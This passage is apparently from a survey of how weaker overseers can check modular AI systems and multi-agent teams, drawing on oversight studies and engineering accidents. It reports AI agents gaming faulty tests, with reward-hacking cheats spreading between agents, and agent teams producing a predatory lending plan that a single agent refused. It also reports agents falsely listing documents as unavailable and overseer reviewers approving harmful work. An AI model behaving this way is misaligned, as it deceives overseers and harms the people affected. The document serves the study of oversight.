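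The preferred AI grader used o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts' marks. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that are correct with the share of met requirements that it finds. If both shares were 83%, about one in six of its "met" marks would be wrong, and it would miss about one in six of the requirements that an agent had met.

That may be good enough for comparing agents, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but not for the weakest-link rule, under which a few false alarms among hundreds of requirements would cause every sound replication to be rejected. The checklist also required detailed knowledge of each paper, so skilled people had done much of the judging before the AI grader started.

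More specific instructions can help a small model check proofs as well as a large one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested four open models and two frontier models on human-graded, competition-level proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. The researchers then used an AI model to search for a set of specialised prompts, each aimed at a typical failure. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

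The prompts told the checker where to look, much as a checklist for each proof would. The smaller models evidently had abilities that a general request to judge the proof did not bring out. These results are more encouraging than those for weak checkers in 2025, perhaps because small models had improved or because the proofs were easier, but they don't show that prompts can supply mathematical knowledge a checker lacks.

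### Splitting text into single claims

Fact-checkers can split a text into short claims and look up each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this with AI-written biographies and measured the share of claims that a reliable source supported. An automated version estimated that share to within 2 percentage points of human judgements. As with PaperBench, the average can be accurate even when some verdicts on individual claims are wrong.

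Other studies disagreed about whether splitting improves fact-checking. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) attributes the disagreement to a trade-off. Short claims can be easier to check, but splitting introduces errors, and the result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the research assistant writes that iron reduced fatigue in women with low iron stores. A careless split produces the claim "iron reduced fatigue", which a checker may reject because it isn't true of people in general, even though the original sentence was correct.

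Splitting can also hide an error. Consider this invented sentence from the assistant's report: "Two hundred tired adults took iron for 12 weeks, and their fatigue scores fell by a third." It contains four claims:

1. Two hundred adults took iron.
2. They were tired at the start.
3. They took it for 12 weeks.
4. Their fatigue scores fell by a third.

A small model with access to the study could confirm all four claims, so a score based on the share of supported claims would be 100%. But suppose another 200 adults took a placebo, and their scores also fell by a third. The sentence would then lead readers to think that iron helped, although the study found no benefit.

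A fifth claim, that fatigue fell more with iron than with the placebo, would expose the problem, and the same small model could check it by comparing two numbers. But whoever splits the sentence has to realise what it implies, which takes some understanding of how trials work.

### Work that describes its own checks

A modular system can give its overseer a record of what each module supposedly did. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such records, which they call procedural traces, affect AI overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations violated one requirement, and the evidence always included a review that revealed the violation.

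The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the trace. Some recommendations came with no trace, some with a short summary, and others with a detailed account of checking each requirement. When a recommendation was faulty, the most elaborate trace also included a claim to have verified the requirement it violated. Each review either named its restaurant or left the overseer to guess which restaurant it was about.

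These traces did not fool the overseers, which caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail. Instead, longer traces made some of them reject more of the good ones. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, the average false alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. The three open-weight models changed most:

| Overseer | False alarms, unlabelled reviews | False alarms, labelled reviews |
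|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Each pair of figures compares results with no trace to results with the most elaborate trace. The results for two Claude Opus models changed much less. In about 60% of the false alarms with unlabelled reviews, the overseer explained that it could not tell which restaurant the evidence described. Naming the restaurant eliminated these explanations. In many of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

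An overseer's confidence may not help identify these mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B's average stated confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Chen and colleagues calculate that the most detailed traces would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

This favours modular systems whose interfaces state clearly which study each figure comes from, rather than giving long assurances that a module has checked it. However, the test covered only 19 tasks with visible errors. A trace might still mislead an overseer when the evidence of an error is missing or spread over several modules.

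### Whether a checker has to be stronger

A model of similar size can be a useful checker if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, do not ask the checker for a verdict. They measure how surprising it finds the answer:

surprise = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the checker gives to each successive word or word fragment. For a one-word answer, the surprise is 2 if the checker gives the word a 50% probability and 100 if it gives the word a 1% probability. High surprise suggests the answer may be wrong.

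On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked made no clear difference to how well this worked. Some of the best results came from pairs of similar size from different developers. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising than a randomly chosen right one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On trivia questions, a stronger checker did help, probably because it had learned facts that the other model hadn't. On school maths problems there was no clear pattern.

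Although the models were equal in size, Qwen-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56%. Every checker in the study was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the results don't show that a weaker one would work. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia, where the two were almost equally accurate, the method did worse than guessing. Asking the checkers directly whether an answer was right worked little better than chance on MMLU. An overseer could therefore use the checkers to flag answers for review, but could not rely on their explicit verdicts.

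There is also evidence for using a different model as the checker when the models are stronger. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so agreement among them did little to separate good proofs from bad ones. Critiques from a different model ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85–90% of the time.

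### Debates and wider gaps in ability

Debate is meant to let a weak judge benefit from the knowledge of two stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help. The debaters could quote the story, so the judges gained information as well as arguments.

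Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less able, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate did consistently better than a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The mixed results matter most for less skilled overseers, because they come from tasks where the judge lacked ability rather than information.

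Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight worsens as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win. In ordinary Elo, a player who is d points weaker has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

At a gap of 400 points, that is 1/11, or about 9%. An oversight task can be easier or harder than this, because its rules may favour one side. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for the overseer:

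| Task | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

They also considered a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each contest easier, but oversight has to succeed at every step. In ordinary Elo, replacing one gap of 400 points with two of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6%. If the rules gave the overseer an advantage worth 600 points, the same change would raise it from 76% to 83%. Intermediate checkers therefore help only if the task already favours the overseer.

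These games did not test modular systems, and general ability only roughly predicts skill at a particular check. Splitting the work might give the overseer the advantage that such a chain needs, for example by reducing a question to whether a number appears in a table. But checking each module separately could favour the opponent if a backdoor depends on several modules.

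## Studies of AI systems built from components

Checking a system one module at a time works only if each module does the job its label names. An overseer who sees a column headed "dose" has to assume that the numbers are doses and that later modules use them as doses. Researchers have tested this assumption in neural networks with named parts, and have also studied how teams of AI agents with separate roles fail.

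### Networks with named parts

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two stages. One network turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores for concepts that people have named. A second network predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade knee arthritis and identify birds. For knees, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A doctor who disagreed with a concept's score could correct it, and the second network would then revise the grade. This looks like an ideal interface for an overseer because the second network receives information about the knee only through a short list of named values.

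But the scores are decimals between 0 and 1, and they can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call "concept leakage". Suppose the first network gives bone spurs a score of 0.91 in mildly affected knees and 0.97 in badly affected ones. A doctor would read both as "spurs present", but the second network could use the difference to grade the knee. If the doctor changed 0.91 to 1 to confirm the spurs, the second network might wrongly grade the knee as badly affected.

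Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. One network scored images of handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and a second network used those scores to tell odd digits from even ones. For images of other digits, the correct answer on both concepts is always no, so the scores should not have helped, but the second network still did better than guessing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues traced which parts of an image determined each score and found that these parts did not correspond to the named concept.

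Rounding every concept score to yes or no removes the information hidden in the decimals, but it lowers accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the prediction needs. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding unnamed concepts and modelling how concepts occur together. The unnamed concepts carry the additional information separately, but an overseer still cannot check what it means. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) developed measures of leakage that predicted how well a model would respond when people corrected its concepts. One popular variant, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, leaked substantially whatever settings they chose.

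Neural module networks answer each question by assembling a network from small modules named for their operations, such as "find", "filter" and "count". To judge whether all the dogs in two photographs are black, the system might find the dogs, filter for black ones and compare the number of black dogs with the total.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) compared the modules' outputs with the intended outputs. When training rewarded only the final answers, a network could answer correctly even though its "find" module had picked out the wrong objects. Other modules had learned to do part of the "find" module's work. Ought expected this effect from end-to-end training, and an overseer who checks the "find" module therefore learns little about whether the answer is right.

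Subramanian and colleagues made three changes that brought the modules' behavior much closer to what their names describe, with little loss of accuracy. They trained modules on examples of correct intermediate outputs. They replaced a flexible counting module, which could do other modules' work, with one that only added up scores. They also kept a module's input for a word such as "black" from carrying information about the rest of the sentence. The first change requires someone who knows what each module should produce, and the other two in effect narrow the interfaces between modules. None of these studies measured how many errors a lay overseer would catch.

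### How teams of agents fail

Agents built on language models usually exchange ordinary text, so an overseer can at least read their messages. Developers give each agent a role, such as planner, programmer or tester, and often use the same underlying model for all of them.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of teams of LLM agents into 14 types. The latest version of the paper covers 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks for building such teams.

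| Group of failures | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | 44.2% | An agent departs from its task or role, repeats steps or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or checks its work incompletely or wrongly |

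Some accounts, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), give 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which come from an earlier version with about 200 traces. The percentages in both versions are shares of the failures that occurred, so they do not show how many failures an overseer would have caught.

The middle row is also not an estimate of f, the share of boundary errors. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) reread traces that carried this label. Of the 423 in their initial pool, 258 came from maths tasks in which the agent's only partner was a program that runs code, so there was no other agent to misunderstand. They then examined 242 traces from other tasks and found 39 that clearly showed an agent failing to account for what another knew or needed. In one, a programmer agent scheduled a daily job by writing hours and minutes in a field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23. The tester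 agent tested the schedule without checking the format. Comparing the field with its specification would have revealed the error. Ishfaq and Melo wanted cases they could turn into training exercises, so their strict criteria may have excluded other real misunderstandings.

Adding agents does not reliably help a team of AI agents correct its errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of debates in both groups, but agents kept a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Some gap is almost inevitable because a debate that ends with a wrong answer must have left an error uncorrected. Comparisons of different designs on the same questions are more informative.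 Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, while letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

Dividing work among agents can also prevent errors. A language model tends to make more mistakes as the text it must track grows. A fresh agent can start from a short summary, but the summary may leave something out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off for an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustration, a single agent fails on about 5% of steps by the 22nd transaction, a fresh agent fails on about 1%, and each handoff loses something important about 2% of the time. With those numbers, giving each transaction to a fresh agent works better than using a single agent for ledgers of 22 or more transactions.

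In a real test with one model, Anchan and Sen gave each agent five transactions. The divided system erred less often than a single agent at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 transactions), as they had predicted from separate measurements of the two effects. The result does not show whether anyone would notice the errors.

### Claims that no other agent checks

Agents that work for different organisations may be unable to open each other's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents under this constraint, in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios that included legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The agents used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

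Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 types of failure. They found that no agent ever went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In one case, an agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser tool was switched off. It could have fetched pages with a script, but the other agents accepted the report and no agent tried again. Many of the documents were private, so an agent often could not have opened the original itself, but it could have asked to see more of it.

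Some of the resulting errors would be hard to spot in a finished report. A lead agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report among the documents "not provided", although another agent had the report and the lead agent had never contacted that agent. The statement looks like a careful disclosure, and a reader would have to check what the other agents hold to find out that it is false. Shekkizhar and colleagues add that an outside observer cannot distinguish such a mistake from deliberate deception without records of what each agent did. Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on whether the task instructions named the missing document and the agent that held it.

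Other errors would be easy for a lay overseer to catch. In a security incident, an agent's written account identified the computer that attackers had broken into, but the form field for the machine to isolate named a different one. Anyone who compared the two would notice. The scenarios were meant to reveal kinds of failure, so the study doesn't estimate how common each kind is in ordinary use.

### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

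Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when an agent can always act correctly on what it sees. Let x be a possible state of the world, C(x) the set of actions that are valid in that state, and Ω(x) what the agent observes. An agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation y,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x with Ω(x) = y

An agent that follows a fixed rule does the same thing in every state that looks the same to it, so at least one action must be valid in all of those states.

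Suppose the extraction table in the research assistant shows that an average fatigue score fell from 30 to 20. Patients improved if a high score means more fatigue, but got worse if it means less. The table is the same in either case, so the calculation module can be sure of avoiding an error only if it is allowed to answer "unclear". An overseer who sees only the table and has to accept or reject the conclusion can't be sure of being right either, however skilled they are. More generally, if k states look the same and each needs a different action, no agent can guarantee more than a 1/k chance of being right, even by choosing at random.

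A team can also fail even when its members together have all the information. For example, three checks on three agents' records might require A and B to match, B and C to match, and A and C to differ. Any two of these checks can pass together, but all three cannot. Heng draws on a result from database theory that checking pairs is enough if the overlaps between agents form a tree, such as a chain from planner to programmer to tester. If the overlaps form a loop, every pair may look consistent even though the checks cannot all be satisfied at once.

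Heng's example of a loop involves three agents that record the length of the same beam. The first converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres, the second converts that to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, and the third converts the inches back to metres and gets 1.016. Someone who knew the right factor could find the mistake by checking one conversion, but an overseer who knew nothing about inches could still see that the length had changed. Checking a round trip can therefore replace some of the knowledge needed to check a single conversion, although it does not show which conversion is wrong.

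In a third kind of failure, a limit applies to the team but no agent is responsible for it. A planner, an executor and a verifier had 20 command runs to share, and each used some for good reasons. They ended up using about three times as many as allowed. Heng tested possible fixes for all three kinds:

| Failure | What did not fix it | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding fact is hidden | More reasoning, reviewers or votes: 12 to 17 of 40 tasks right, where guessing gets about 13 | One sentence stating the fact: 40 of 40 right |
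| Records conflict around a loop | Checking pairs of records: 9 of 40 merged sets contained conflicts | Checking the whole network: none of 40 did |
| The team overspends a shared limit | Showing agents the running total: 4 of 5 teams overspent | A program that refused the 21st run: none of 5 did |

These are small tests, and Heng works for a company, Tote AI. Heng also found that ordinary tools such as ledgers and version checks did equally well where they already held the necessary information. The appeal of these fixes for a less skilled overseer is that a program does the checking, but no procedure can catch a conflict over something that nobody included in the model.

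### Tracing a failure to its source

In 1972, Parnas quoted a textbook's claim that engineers would be able to trace faults to particular modules. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether this is true for teams of agents. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems. For each failure, experts identified the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

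Three experts in AI agents spent a total of 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial judgements. They sometimes had to visit a website themselves to decide whether an agent had overlooked something on it.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find which agent made the mistake and at which step. The model read the whole record at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half of the record that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows its accuracy when it was not given the right answer to the task, as is usual for an overseer. People had designed one of the teams, Magentic-One, and a program had assembled the rest for particular tasks.

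| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Judging one step at a time, which is closest to checking modules separately, was the worst way to find the responsible agent. In the assembled teams it did worse than guessing. GPT-4o needed to see how the agents' actions fitted together before it could tell whose mistake mattered. Judging one step at a time did help it find the exact step at fault in Magentic-One's records, but it was still wrong more than 90% of the time. In the assembled teams, no method found that step more often than guessing would. In the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy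 fell almost to zero.

The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better, though today's models are much stronger. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that a small model trained for this task outperformed larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18%. Even weak methods can be useful to a developer with many failures to study. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures.

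Later work questions whether each failure has a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has several experts annotate each record, because a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes disagreed about the cause even when they saw the same final response and the correct answer. It also found that failed runs often finish without any error signal.

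That last finding matters because these attribution tests started with runs already known to have failed, so they measure diagnosis rather than detection. They also did not include undivided systems for comparison, so they cannot show whether dividing the work made diagnosis easier or harder. They do show that having separate agents with names and roles is not enough to make a fault easy to locate.

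### Teams that drop a constraint

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team built on the same model, but examined conduct, not diagnosis. Both were given 12 tasks. In ten, based on real enforcement cases in the United States, an AI consultancy advised a client whose goals invited illegal or harmful conduct. The other two were to program a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

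With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the client's business goals better than single agents did but complied less with Anthropic's published rules for the model's conduct. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from lending, and its data showed that poorer customers paid more in fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products. A team wrote a plan to focus on low-income areas, along with documents to defend it to regulators. Single agents refused more often overall, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores.

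Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that dividing the task was partly responsible. An agent asked only for financial projections could do them correctly without considering whom the plan would hurt, since its instructions did not mention that. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The gap in the instructions resembles the boundary error in the secret payment case, where none of GPT-5-mini's 14 subtasks covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously.

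Reviewers inside the teams did little to help, as they usually ran existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent proposed a news recommendation method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. These observations come from transcripts, so they do not give a detection rate.

Crowdworkers without expertise in ethics rated 74 complete consultancy proposals without knowing who had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72. The crowdworkers' ratings agreed only moderately with the AI grader's, but for this kind of error, a lay person may do better by reading the finished plan than by approving each agent's contribution.

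The gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and teams improved equally. GPT-4.1 had little gap because it scored low on ethics both alone and in teams.

### A cheat that spreads after a reviewer catches it

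Even a reviewer that catches nearly every error may not protect the rest of a system. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

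When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Once that record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents that copy each other this way make correlated errors.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. Vaid does not give the reviewer's false alarm rate in this experiment, and the cheats were probably easier to recognise than a subtle error in a long program.

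Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning about the test and the rule, and only two after a second warning. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

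A narrow interface between agents seems to have limited the spread of cheating from one task to the next. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated.

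## Accidents in which a module boundary hid the fault

The agent teams described so far failed mostly on tasks that researchers had set. Undetected faults between modules have also destroyed a rocket and a spacecraft, contributed to a death and taken websites offline for hours. Investigators, or the companies responsible, worked out what information each side of the boundary had and why its checks passed. Anyone could have found some of these faults by comparing two numbers, but only an expert could have imagined the others.

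### The wrong unit in a file

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was going into orbit. During the flight, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled which way it pointed. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) a file with the size of each push, which the navigators used to calculate the spacecraft's path.

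According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave the pushes in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software treated each push as less than a quarter of its real size. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because the spacecraft had a lopsided solar panel.

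The error was local to the ground software. The specification named the right unit, and the spacecraft's onboard software did the same calculation correctly. But the developers of the ground software had not used the specification properly in testing, and NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested that software end to end. The navigators assumed that the file met its specification.

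Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they could tell that it understated the effect of the thruster firings. They could not tell by how much, because they measured the spacecraft's speed only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. They tried to resolve the problem by email and did not file a formal report.

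The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on its first approach. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could not survive below 80 kilometres, and its actual altitude was later calculated to be 57. The navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, and the use of the wrong unit was discovered two days later.

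A unit printed beside each number would have let even a lay reader compare the file with the specification, though this might not have been enough, since the software could have printed "newton-seconds" beside figures in pound-seconds. The spacecraft's own calculations of its changes in speed, which it was sending to Earth, offered a better check. NASA's investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake, but the navigators didn't learn that the figures existed until long after launch.

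### Counting fields and rows

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike's program looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on a computer with patterns the company sends out. Each pattern has numbered fields. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

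A program called the Content Validator checked every update before release. It relied on the definition, so its checks were based on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The 12 automated test cases, a stress test and the first few updates that customers received all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The code that processed the updates therefore never needed a 21st value. One of the patterns released on 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. That code tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and because it was running in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

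CrowdStrike had run many checks, but none compared the number of values with the form's definition, and several successful releases made the form look safe. On the day of the outage, the company wrote a check that makes this comparison when engineers build the program. CrowdStrike ran it on every other kind of form and found no more mismatches. The company also added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, tests that put a specific pattern in every field, and a staged release that reaches a few computers before the rest.

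A less skilled overseer could compare 20 with 21 without knowing anything about computer security if someone put the two numbers side by side, but one was in a file of definitions and the other was in the program's code.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025 in a product built around a machine-learning model. The model scores how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot rather than a person. Every five minutes, a database query generates a new file listing the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses.

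Cloudflare (2025) explained the failure on the day it happened. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database. This had worked because the query had access to only one database. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions to give it access to a second one, which contained the underlying data, and the file filled up with duplicates.

The bot-scoring module could hold at most 200 features and normally used about 60. Cloudflare reports that the change more than doubled the number of rows and that the bad file contained more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the published figures do not fully explain how the file exceeded the limit.

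This module did check the number of features, but its code could not continue when the number was too high, so the program stopped and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the module gave every request a score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. An overseer would have more trouble noticing this second failure, because a score of zero looks like an ordinary result.

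The fault was slow to trace even though the modules were separate. Cloudflare was updating its database servers gradually, so for a while some of the new files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. They spent the first hour and a half on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the faulty software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began.

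A program could have counted the rows in each new file, looked for duplicates and kept the previous file if anything was wrong. Cloudflare now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users.

Both outages are as much evidence for better interfaces as they are against modularity. Dividing the work let engineers state or assume a number in two places, and the two numbers did not match. But an undivided program can also run past the end of a list, and a boundary gives engineers an obvious place to put a check. Counting fields or rows takes little computation and is easy for a person to understand.

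### A working part on a different rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The fault began in its guidance unit, which measured the rocket's position and movement. A separate main computer used those measurements to steer the engines. Engineers had reused the guidance unit's software, almost unchanged, from the earlier Ariane 4, where it worked well.

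The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to a single number in code that aligns the guidance unit on the launch pad and serves no purpose after take-off. On Ariane 4, this code kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

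The alignment software calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the engine start sequence began, the value exceeded the limit. The error caused the guidance unit to shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit with the same software had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.

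In a second error after the shutdown, the main computer treated diagnostic information from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart and exploded.

The engineers had identified seven variables whose values might be too large to fit, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for horizontal speed on Ariane 5. The source code contained no direct reference to the reasoning, and outside reviewers would have had to find it among a large volume of documents.

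Two kinds of test could have exposed the fault, but each team relied on work that the other had not done. The supplier tested the guidance unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The team that simulated whole flights used the new path but replaced the guidance units with simplified software models, partly because it considered the real units already fully tested.

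The boundary error was in the specification, which the supplier had followed, so checking the unit against it would have found nothing wrong. Engineers could have made the error local by writing down the highest horizontal speed the software could handle. A less skilled overseer could then have compared this limit with the new rocket's planned speed. The Inquiry Board recommended that every critical device come with a statement of such limits.

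It also recommended that reviewers "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". A less skilled overseer would struggle to meet this standard, because they can easily confirm that someone tested the guidance unit but may not know to ask which flight path the test used.

### A pedestrian who became a new object

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The system reported no sensor failure or other fault during the trip.

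Uber's software handled each object in stages. It used data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to label the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and the object's previous positions. Finally, it planned the car's movements to avoid the predicted path.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains what went wrong between the first two stages. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it could not detect that the object was moving. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object labeled "other". The table shows the results.

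| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
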